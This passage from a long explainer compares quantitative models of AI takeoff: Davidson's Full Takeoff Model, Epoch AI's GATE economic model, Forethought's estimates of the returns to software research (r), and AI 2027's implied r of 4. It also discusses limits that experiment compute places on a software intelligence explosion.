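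Davidson lists several reasons this could be wrong. Software progress might have become much harder by then, or researchers might have to wait for compute-heavy experiments and months-long training runs. And if training AI capable of full automation took less than 10²⁸ FLOP, the world might not have enough chips to run the AI workers needed for a large speedup. He still expects superintelligence within a year.

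Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson separately estimated a 65% chance of a software-only singularity, his term for a software intelligence explosion. If it happened, the median gain in effective compute would be two to three orders of magnitude, less than the four between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all.

### Why AI 2027 is faster

AI 2027 goes well past human-level AI in about a year, even with constant training compute. Part of the difference comes from when each model's acceleration happens. In Davidson's simulations, software progress becomes about 15 times faster between ten years and one year before full automation. During those years, partly automated research makes many of the easier discoveries and adds to the cumulative research total, so every later doubling takes more work. AI 2027's takeoff starts with AI that has mastered coding and already makes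 research five times faster, so it includes the entire rise from there to 2,000 times faster.

The two models also differ in what better software does once AI can perform every task. In Davidson's production function, it provides more AI workers of human ability. In AI 2027, AI researchers become better than any human at choosing experiments, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250 without increasing their number. Davidson's model has no equivalent step because he built it to study the lead-up to full automation.

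Measuring progress in effective compute may also understate what research can achieve. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for software that makes AI more capable with the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too little to cover new kinds of ability, a concern that also led them to use named milestones. The model's software ceiling allows efficiency to grow by a factor of 10¹², so it does not explain the difference.

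### Objections and replies

The model assumes that 2020 algorithms could have produced human-level AI with enough compute, and that research only reduces the amount of compute needed. It has no variable for data, so it can't represent a profession that stays unautomated because nobody has recorded how its members work. Davidson acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a fuller model would measure a gap in compute and data together. Takeoff would be slower if the missing data took years to collect, and faster if companies could produce it quickly.

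The history of game-playing AI gives a reason to expect a slower takeoff. AI took decades to go from amateur to champion level in chess and Go, so crossing the human range in most jobs within ten years may seem unlikely. Davidson replies that investment in game-playing programs grew more slowly and that AI did not help to develop them. The relevant range may also be narrower, because people who earn a living from a task vary less in skill than the general population. He considers the question very important but does not settle it.

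Another objection is that the formula in the model's code calculates the training requirement for every share of tasks from just two inputs, the requirement for full automation and the gap. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 10³². The formula then lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, even though nothing has changed for the easy tasks. As a result, AI reaches 6% of tasks, the level at which the model assumes that investment takes off, about two and a half years sooner. With the requirements for easy tasks held fixed, takeoff in this example lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson argues that if the hard tasks are spread widely, the easy ones probably are too, which is a reasonable guess, but the formula assumes that it always holds.

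The trade-off between the speed and date of takeoff has a similar weakness. It holds when a user of the model changes only the gap, but in reality whatever widens the gap could have other effects. For instance, if AI is hard to fit into existing workplaces, it may also be a poor substitute for the remaining researchers, which could make takeoff slower and full automation later.

Automation also creates new kinds of work, so AI that can do every task from 2020 may not be able to do every task that exists when it arrives. Davidson suggests adding the new tasks to the training requirement and making unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck. But the requirement would then depend on how the economy changes during takeoff, which is part of what the model is supposed to predict.

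### Updating the inputs

The main set of simulations gives a median date of 2043 for full automation. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly different run, with a median date of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. Changes to the inputs shift the results far more than the difference between these runs.

Some people considered Davidson's median training requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP high, so he repeated the simulations with a median of about 10³¹. Full automation then came in late 2033, and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, with 80% of runs between 0.5 and 6.1 years. In 10% of runs, full automation came by 2027.

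Davidson's assumption that software efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years also looks too cautious now. He wrote that a more aggressive figure would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. Epoch AI's newer best guess is a tenfold gain each year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

Investment has also risen sooner than the model predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the rush of money into AI that Davidson predicted had not yet happened when he released his work in January 2023. He expected it to start once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and in 2023 he put the actual share below 1%. An earlier rush brings full automation closer, but it can also lengthen takeoff, because companies that have already devoted a large share of the world's chips to their biggest training runs have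 less room to increase that share later. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes scaling up early as a sure way to prevent a sudden leap across the gap.

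## GATE: AI progress inside a model of the whole economy

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates a world economy in which AI gradually takes over human work. In Davidson's model, spending on AI rises according to fixed rules. GATE instead calculates how much the world would spend if it knew exactly what the money would achieve, and this spending determines the pace of automation.

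GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute, and the automation module turns effective compute into work done by AI. The economic module combines this work with human labour and capital to produce output, some of which pays for more AI.

### Dividing up world output

The simulation starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion a year. Each year it divides output among five uses:

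- Consumption, the only use that directly benefits anyone.
- Conventional capital, such as buildings and machines.
- Chips, along with the factories and data centres they need.
- Hardware research.
- Software research.

Chips become expensive when the world buys many at once, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. With the default settings in *GATE*, the cost is:

spending / value of existing chips = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8

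Here x is the year's new computing capacity as a fraction of existing capacity, and the value of existing chips is what they would cost in small quantities. About 30% of chips wear out each year, and replacing those costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip. Adding as much capacity as already exists costs ten times the normal price.

Money for software research goes into a different equation:

yearly growth of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

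S is software efficiency and I is annual spending on software research, which starts at $5 billion. The exponent φ sets how much harder research becomes as software improves, and λ sets how much faster it goes with more money. The constant θ makes efficiency initially double about every 16 months. Hardware research follows the same equation with different numbers. Efficiency also grows more slowly as it approaches a ceiling, which for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level.

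### From compute to work

The planner splits effective compute between training and inference. Training extends the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference runs "digital workers" on tasks within that range.

In GATE, AI can do 10% of all economically useful tasks at the start, including physical ones. It can't do any more until effective training compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5 FLOP. Longer reasoning can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so automation can begin to rise above 10% with a training run of 10^28 effective FLOP and reach 100% with one of 10^34. The largest run in the starting year is 5 × 10^25.

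Harder tasks also need more inference compute. Replacing one worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task, a figure based on early software for recognising printed characters. For the hardest task, it takes 10²⁴ FLOP a year, somewhat more than common estimates for a human brain.

Human and digital workers are interchangeable on any task that AI can do. The model combines all tasks into total labour, T, and then calculates output, Y:

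T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Tᵢ is the work done on task i, K is conventional capital, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. As in Davidson's model, ρ sets how much the remaining human tasks limit output, and its default value here is −0.65. If AI labour is unlimited on a share f of tasks and the displaced workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)^1.65 with the same capital. This factor is 1.8 when f is 30%, 3.1 when it is 50%, and 45 when it is 90%.

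### A planner with perfect foresight

A single imaginary planner makes every decision about spending and compute. It maximises the total well-being of a typical household over time:

∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, g is the population growth rate, 0.25% a year, and β discounts the future at 5% a year. η, set at 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an additional dollar is worth about 37% as much as before.

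The planner therefore has two reasons to consume now, since it discounts the future and expects people to be much richer later. It still invests heavily because it knows from the start how much compute each task requires and that AI will eventually do all of them. The computer finds the best plan by repeatedly adjusting 160 years of decisions until well-being stops rising.

Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid guessing how AI companies will compete. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market would lead to the same choices. Real companies keep only part of the benefit of their research and do not know whether full automation is possible, so they would normally invest less than the planner.

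### The default scenario

The planner immediately moves a large part of the economy into AI. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* put the initial investment at 20% of world output. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, later reported 24%, or about $25 trillion in 2025, far more than actual spending. They explain that because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth an enormous investment.

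The growth figure that attracted the most attention is 23% for world output in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. It does not appear in the text of the paper or the documentation, but Potlogea and Ho confirm that it is the model's default result, though they consider it "extremely unlikely" to come true.

In Potlogea and Ho's results, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. The production equation shows how this could happen. Going from 10% to 30% of tasks can raise output by half with the same capital, which is 23% growth a year if it takes two years. The least believable assumption is that the world could build the chips, automate another fifth of all work and find new jobs for the displaced workers in that time.

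Growth above 30% a year, which economists call explosive, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches full automation in 2034 with its default settings. If AI can do about 30% of tasks in 2027, automating the remaining 70% takes about seven years. That is slower than Davidson's median of three years from 20% to 100%, even though GATE's planner spends far more. The two are not strictly comparable, because Davidson counts only cognitive tasks.

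Users can make the simulation more conservative with three optional settings. The first makes research less rewarding for investors than for society, the second makes the planner unsure how much AI can automate, and the third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three on, Potlogea and Ho still get growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. They also still get explosive growth around full automation.

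The uncertainty setting is limited because it changes only the planner's beliefs. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it reaching 100%. Combined with the research setting, this lowered initial investment to about 15% of output. In the simulation itself, however, AI always reaches the highest level the planner considers possible, so once automation passes 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is coming.

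### Why better software barely speeds up software research

In AI 2027 and the Full Takeoff Model, AI systems do research themselves, while in GATE the planner pays for software research with a share of world output. Better software increases the research budget only by making digital workers more plentiful, which raises output.

*GATE* justifies this as a simplification, since money can pay for human or AI researchers and the model therefore does not need to track them separately. But the default value of λ, 0.14, is based on how research works today. Data on the chess program Stockfish suggest an exponent of about 0.4 for research labour. Epoch AI multiplies this by 0.35 because more spending does not produce a proportional increase in research labour. When companies compete for a limited number of human researchers, for example, some of the money goes into higher pay. The exponent stays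 at 0.14 even after AI can do all the work, when a company could add researchers by running more copies of the AI.

As a result, doubling the software research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Even if the planner spent all $110 trillion of world output on software research, progress would be only about four times as fast as at the start. In AI 2027, takeoff begins with a fivefold speedup and ends with a 2,000-fold one.

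Suppose software efficiency doubles after AI can do every task, while the stocks of chips and capital stay the same, the planner spends a constant share of output on software research, and the software ceiling is still far away. The number of digital workers then doubles, which raises output, and therefore the research budget, by 57%. The table compares this feedback loop with a version in which the additional AI workers do the research themselves and experiments do not hold them back.

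| Effect of one doubling of software efficiency | GATE, exponents in the paper | GATE, returns in the documentation | AI workers do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in research input | 57% more money | 57% more money | 100% more labour |
| Speedup from the extra input | 7% | 7% | 32% |
| Slowdown because research is harder | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Net change in the speed of progress | 15% slower | 1% slower | 6% faster |

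GATE has two columns because Epoch AI's publications give different values of φ. The paper sets φ at 0.32, which is the labour exponent of 0.4 divided by estimated returns of 1.25. The documentation gives the same returns but defines them as λ/φ, with λ at 0.14, which implies that φ is only 0.11. With either value, software progress slows unless the economy also builds more chips and capital. The last column uses the paper's value of φ and the labour exponent from the chess data. The change from slowing to accelerating therefore comes entirely from the model's definition of research input.

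Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE does not allow a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense. In GATE, software efficiency could grow by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. In most accounts of such an explosion, AI improves rapidly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy has barely changed.

Davidson's model divides AI research into tasks that AI takes over one by one. The AI Futures Project describes GATE the same way, but GATE's tasks are those of the general economy, and its research consists only of spending. Like Davidson, the AI Futures Project lets AI contribute directly to research in its own model, because its main aim is to forecast how much AI will speed up AI research. This also fits how a company would behave, since it could put a new AI system to work on research as soon as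 training finished, without waiting for world output to grow.

GATE has an advantage over a model of software alone because it includes the cost of chips and the effect of AI on the wider economy, which determine how quickly a company could get more computing power. But its planner can allocate effective compute only to training or to digital workers in the general economy, not to research experiments or AI researchers.

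### What outside economists made of it

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell argued that even if AI that could do all mental work arrived tomorrow, perhaps a quarter of the world's work could be automated without new equipment. For growth to pass 20%, companies would have to automate nearly all of that quarter within two years. Miners and cleaners would still work by hand, and their output also counts towards world growth.

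Their doubts were mostly about how AI would affect the economy. Both thought scaling alone had a good chance of producing very powerful AI soon. Benzell allowed for something like an intelligence explosion within a few years, but did not expect it to raise world output so quickly.

Changing the settings did not make the results much more conservative. Fradkin made automation start at a higher level of compute, which delayed the surge in growth by only a year, from 2027 to 2028. Benzell raised the compute needed for full automation to 10⁴¹ FLOP, the highest value allowed, and still got growth of 10% a year within a decade. Benzell concluded that the model has no realistic way to represent a future without a takeoff. Users can stop automation at 80% of tasks, for example, but Epoch AI says the results up to that point are usually similar to those without the limit.

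Benzell and Fradkin also objected to the single planner. Competing AI companies train similar models at the same time, so Benzell suggested dividing the training compute by about five, the number of leading companies. This adjustment is small compared with the growth in GATE's training runs, which spans many orders of magnitude. The more serious problem is that the planner's preferences determine how much the world saves. Benzell had advised Epoch AI to let users set the savings rate directly, since government deficits and a shift of income from workers to owners of capital could change it in either direction.

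Another objection was that ρ applies equally to every pair of tasks. Benzell saw no way to estimate how well trimming hedges can substitute for driving a bus, and thought that a few essential tasks would probably hold back the economy more than the average suggests, making growth slower than in the default scenario. But Benzell and Fradkin found the model too cautious in one respect. Its AI never invents anything outside computing, so factories and machines are no more productive after full automation than in 2025.

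They both still praised GATE for distinguishing compute for training from compute for running AI workers, though Fradkin was more interested in a choice it leaves out, between using compute for existing work and using it for more AI research. Fradkin also thought the project gave economists and AI researchers a clearer set of assumptions to argue about.

### Close to full automation and beyond

Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly both shortly before and after full automation. Before full automation, one reason may be that the results depend heavily on the last few tasks, about which forecasters know the least. In the production equation, if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited, automating 90% of all tasks can multiply output by 45, and automating 99% can multiply it by about 2,000.

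In GATE, training is valuable mainly because it increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Once AI can do everything people do, the planner stops training and uses all the compute to run digital workers. A real company, however, would have good reason to keep training, since better AI could do valuable work that no human can. AI 2027's last two stages, from the level of the best human researcher to superintelligence, take place entirely after the point where GATE's planner stops training.

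GATE also holds the level of technology constant, which rules out some of the fastest outcomes in advance. Epoch AI explains that letting AI improve technology in general would often make growth accelerate without limit. The planner would then face infinite future consumption, and the method for finding the best plan would no longer work. Epoch AI notes that models of this kind often predict that growth will level off after full automation, and it wants to test whether that still happens when AI can also invent new technology.

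GATE is more informative about the supply of AI labour in the year after automation. If the planner doubles its spending on chips when it is already expanding capacity very fast, it gets only about 19% more new chips that year. Rapid growth in the number of AI workers would then have to come mainly from better software or chip designs, and GATE's software research is slow to respond. An AI company that reinvested its AI labour in research might not face the same limit, but GATE cannot be used to test this. Its standard simulation also runs in one-year steps, so AI 2027's median takeoff of thirteen months would last little more than one step.

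## How fast research returns diminish

AI-driven research accelerates if better software adds research labour faster than further improvements become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month.

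Suppose that the first doubling takes 2 papers, which one AI writes in two months, and that each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two AIs then need three months to write the next 6 papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes about five weeks, and any number of doublings fits within eight months. Progress stays at a steady pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because every doubling then takes two months.

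### The condition for acceleration

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this idea into a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives progress but each further improvement needs more research than the last. Leaving experiment compute aside, their law is:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, R is research labour and a is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

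Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour is proportional to the level of software. Replacing R with S gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. The returns to software research, *r*, are λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Since a doubling takes less time when growth is faster, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. In terms of *r*, this is:

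2^(λ(1/r − 1))

The formula works only if S is measured by its effect on research. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as a doubling of S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Making the AI smarter or faster can also count, but someone has to judge how many extra copies the improvement is worth.

Forethought works through two cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the exponent is 0.43, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which may be close to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and chips together. If *r* is 3, the exponent is −0.67, so each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the last. The next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula gives an infinite software level in less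 than three months, though real software would approach some limit first.

For a given *r*, λ affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. Davidson and Houlden lower λ to about 0.3 to allow for a fixed supply of experiment compute as well as the difficulty of working in parallel. With an *r* of 3, each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and progress under the formula becomes infinite after almost eight months.

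| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, λ = 1 | Same, λ = 0.3 | Software doublings before progress is twice as fast, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 4.4 |

A change in *r* matters most when *r* is close to 1. Raising *r* from 1.2 to 2 cuts the number of doublings in the last column by two thirds, while raising it from 2 to 4 cuts the remaining number by a third.

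### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates their work by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. The most relevant estimate comes from Epoch AI's work on computer vision. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in the field, and found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative effort (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4).

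Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought gives these less weight because three of the four do not involve deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures savings in data instead of compute.

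All these figures leave out some of the gains from software research. Eth and Davidson thought that methods applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, might double *r*, and that new capabilities might double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, report that the range falls to 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited experiment compute. They put the chance that the software loop could accelerate by itself at about 50%.

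Other feedback loops make acceleration more likely, because the values of *r* for separate loops can be added. Davidson and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 4 for chip technology, then reduce it further because current chip designs may be near their physical limits. They give a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate. Adding robots that build chip factories raises this to 90%.

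For the software loop, Davidson and Houlden started with the estimate for computer vision and corrected it step by step.

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve AI after its main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
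| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to develop algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy discoveries run out before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimated doubling times for training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, but part of that gain may have come from designing algorithms for ever larger computers. OpenAI measured only the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and found a doubling time of 16 months. The last correction assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero over the ten orders of magnitude of improvement left before software reaches its ceiling. Software would have improved by three of those orders of magnitude by 2030.

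The upward and downward corrections nearly cancel, so the final estimate is close to the original 1.4. Whether it is above 1 depends on the first correction, which converts better training into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, although they put more weight on the experiments. If the other corrections change *r* by the same proportions, a factor of 1.7 gives a final value of 1.02 and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. With no allowance for capabilities, *r* would be 0.6.

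Davidson and Houlden assume that the estimate of 1.2 for *r* could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which implies a 58% chance that *r* is above 1.

### How large an explosion?

An *r* above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not that the total amount of progress is large. To estimate that total, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the stock of chips stays fixed. These AI researchers are weaker than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher, and Davidson and Houlden consider them closer to a superhuman coder.

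Apart from *r*, two inputs affect the results most. One is how much faster software progress becomes when this AI arrives, which the paper puts at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The other is the distance to the software ceiling, which it puts, largely by guesswork, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The estimate of the initial speedup is based on the same researcher interviews and AI 2027 estimates as the multiplier for a SAR, along with a calculation from the growth model. In the model, making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up progress by only 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, because experiment compute does not grow. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they also get in each other's way, for a total speedup of 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below 15 because weaker AI would already have made many of the easier discoveries.

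The simulation draws the inputs at random many times. After each doubling of software, it lowers *r* by a constant amount, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the distance to the ceiling if *r* starts at 1.2, and for the first half if *r* starts at 2.

The results are in years of AI progress at the recent rate:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
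|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of the recent rate of progress to growth in computing power. Software alone must therefore make six years of progress at its recent rate to produce three years of overall progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

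Much of this progress would happen even without acceleration. A constant eightfold speedup in software would produce four years of overall progress in one year. With all inputs at their medians, progress under the doubling formula peaks at about 15% above its starting rate, then slows as returns fall. The 60% figure is therefore mainly a forecast about the initial speedup. Fitting ten years of progress into one usually also takes strong acceleration, which requires a distant ceiling and an *r* that stays high until software gets close to it.

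Davidson and Houlden also tested whether the time needed to train each new model would change the results. In their test, whenever research becomes twice as fast, the company uses one doubling of software efficiency to halve its training time instead of making the AI more capable. The chance of three years' progress in one year went from 56% to 57%. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, probably because this simulation starts earlier, with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

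Davidson and Houlden compared their results with AI 2027 by estimating how much ordinary progress its milestones represent. They roughly estimate that the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is about six years of progress beyond the starting point, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) about four years further. AI 2027's median forecast therefore fits ten years of progress into thirteen months. They give about a 20% chance to faster progress than that, but they describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little trust in its exact numbers.

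### Where AI 2027's value of 4 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated *r* from their other estimates rather than using it to make their forecast. In their forecast, ten years of research produce an automated median researcher and five more produce a SAR, so research effort increases by log₂(15/10), or 0.58 doublings. They also estimated that the progress multiplier would rise fivefold over this stage, which is log₂(5), or 2.32 doublings. Dividing 2.32 by 0.58 gives an *r* of 4.

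This calculation counts doublings of the progress multiplier, while Forethought counts doublings of software. Under the growth law, both methods give the same *r*. If a constant human staff works for t years, software reaches a level proportional to t^(1/β). AI labour is proportional to that level, and the multiplier is proportional to AI labour raised to the power λ. The multiplier is therefore proportional to t^(λ/β). Since *r* = λ/β, it doubles *r* times whenever the years of research double.

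The same calculation gives lower values of *r* for AI 2027's later stages. From SAR to SIAR, the multiplier rises tenfold while total research goes from 15 years to 34, so *r* is about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, the multiplier rises eightfold while total research goes from 34 years to 129, so *r* is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project later reported nearly the same values, 2.77 and 1.56. AI 2027 therefore includes diminishing returns, but in the median case *r* stays above 1 until superintelligence.

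The value of 4 is as uncertain as the guess of five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that guess runs from 1 year, which implies an *r* of 17, to 25 years, which implies an *r* of 1.3. *r* would fall below 1 only if humans needed more than 40 years to get from an automated median researcher to a SAR. The probability of an *r* below 1 is about 5% under Kokotajlo and Lifland's distribution and 42% under Davidson and Houlden's range. This difference explains much of the disagreement about acceleration.

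Other published values lie between these positions or below them. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2 for the point when AI has fully automated AI research. They consider this compatible with their own forecast because it lies within both sides' uncertainty. The value of 4 is just above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI about the value of automating research, expect *r* to be near or below 1. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their argument, research depends too heavily on experiments and data for more labour to sustain it. Even if *r* started above 1, it would soon fall below 1, and software efficiency would rise less than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, expect efficiency to rise by at least several orders of magnitude.

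### Efficiency or capability?

Kokotajlo and Lifland say their *r* is higher mainly because they think Davidson's doubling of *r* is too small an adjustment for new capabilities. They would measure software progress both "down", by how much less compute new algorithms need to match old AI, and "up", by how much more compute old algorithms would need to match new AI. The "up" number is much larger if old algorithms improve little with extra compute.

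The comparison of transformers with the older LSTM design supports part of this argument. With thirty times as much training compute, the transformer's advantage grew from 2.7 doublings to 4.7, so measuring the same invention at the larger scale would raise *r* by a factor of about 1.8, close to Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2. An *r* of 4 would require a factor of about 6.7 if their other corrections stayed the same. A comparison over a wider range of compute might produce a factor that large.

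Measuring up can also exaggerate the feedback. The growth law depends on how much more research the new AI can do, and that amount is finite even if old algorithms could not match the AI with any amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland address the right question more directly by using a survey about median and top employees to estimate the benefit of better researchers. But their high *r* also depends on humans needing only five years to make that improvement, a number that neither the survey nor the argument about measuring up supports.

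Davidson and Houlden also estimated *r* with a simpler measure that leaves out new capabilities and counts only how efficiently a company can run an AI of fixed ability. They still got about 1 to 2. They lowered the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1 because a gain in training efficiency can produce a smaller gain in running efficiency. They then raised it to account for methods such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network. They concluded that *r* was fairly likely to be above 1 even without new capabilities.

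That conclusion leaves out the three downward corrections in their main estimate, for experiment compute, hardware scale and the loss of easy discoveries. Together, these multiply *r* by about 0.3, which would reduce the range here from 1–2 to about 0.3–0.6, well below the level needed for acceleration. Some of the corrections may be smaller for running costs, since methods like pruning can be tested on existing models. But if they apply even roughly, a software intelligence explosion requires AI to become better at research as well as cheaper to run. The outcome then depends on the factor that converts capability into an equivalent number of researchers, which is among the hardest to measure.

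### Weak data on inputs and outputs

Epoch AI has since questioned the data behind estimates like its own. In November 2025 it published central estimates of *r* above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but with wide uncertainty intervals, and explained why even those might be misleading.

The number of papers published in a field is a poor measure of the research that improved its software. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. These owe much to computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the effort behind them. Adding all computer vision papers would be no better, because most have nothing to do with language models.

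An estimate of *r* based only on the staff and computing power of AI companies leaves out academic research, which also gives companies ideas. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of companies. If so, total research effort has grown more slowly than company effort, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

Measurements of software progress are just as limited. Researchers usually have only an average growth rate over several years, so they assume that progress was steady. If the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 sped up progress, the average would not show it. This makes it hard to tell whether *r* is falling, which matters as much for a long takeoff as the current value of *r*.

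Most models also represent better AI as a larger number of AIs, although unlimited copies of GPT-2 would contribute almost nothing to research. Accounting for intelligence could raise or lower *r*. Smarter researchers may be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise *r*. But if research output is also measured by intelligence, which has probably grown more slowly than effective compute, *r* would be lower.

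The growth law itself has only indirect support. Forethought points out that for several decades the costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. Economists have used similar laws to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied. In those cases, though, research effort usually grew by a few percent a year. Takeoff models apply the law to research labour that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has tested it at that pace.

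Epoch AI also estimated *r* without counting papers, using OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Measured as continuous rates, the company's staff grew by about 85% a year and its spending on compute by about 130%. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research input, that input grew by about 115% a year. Training efficiency for language models improved by about 110% a year, which puts *r* just below 1. This estimate assumes that labour and experiment compute grow together. If only labour grows and the other assumptions hold, the effective value falls to about a third of that.

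## Limits from experiment compute and parallel work

In the growth law Forethought uses, each doubling of AI researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, whether a company has a thousand or a trillion. But researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run.

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week. Extra AI researchers could plan each experiment better, catch bugs and stop failed runs early. Once they were learning as much as possible from the available compute, another million researchers would add nothing. Progress would then slow, because each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

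### How low is the ceiling?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, puts this objection into a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, similar to the one in the Full Takeoff Model:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at one half, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays at today's level, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's speed. The table gives the speed for different amounts of labour at this fixed level of compute.

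| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
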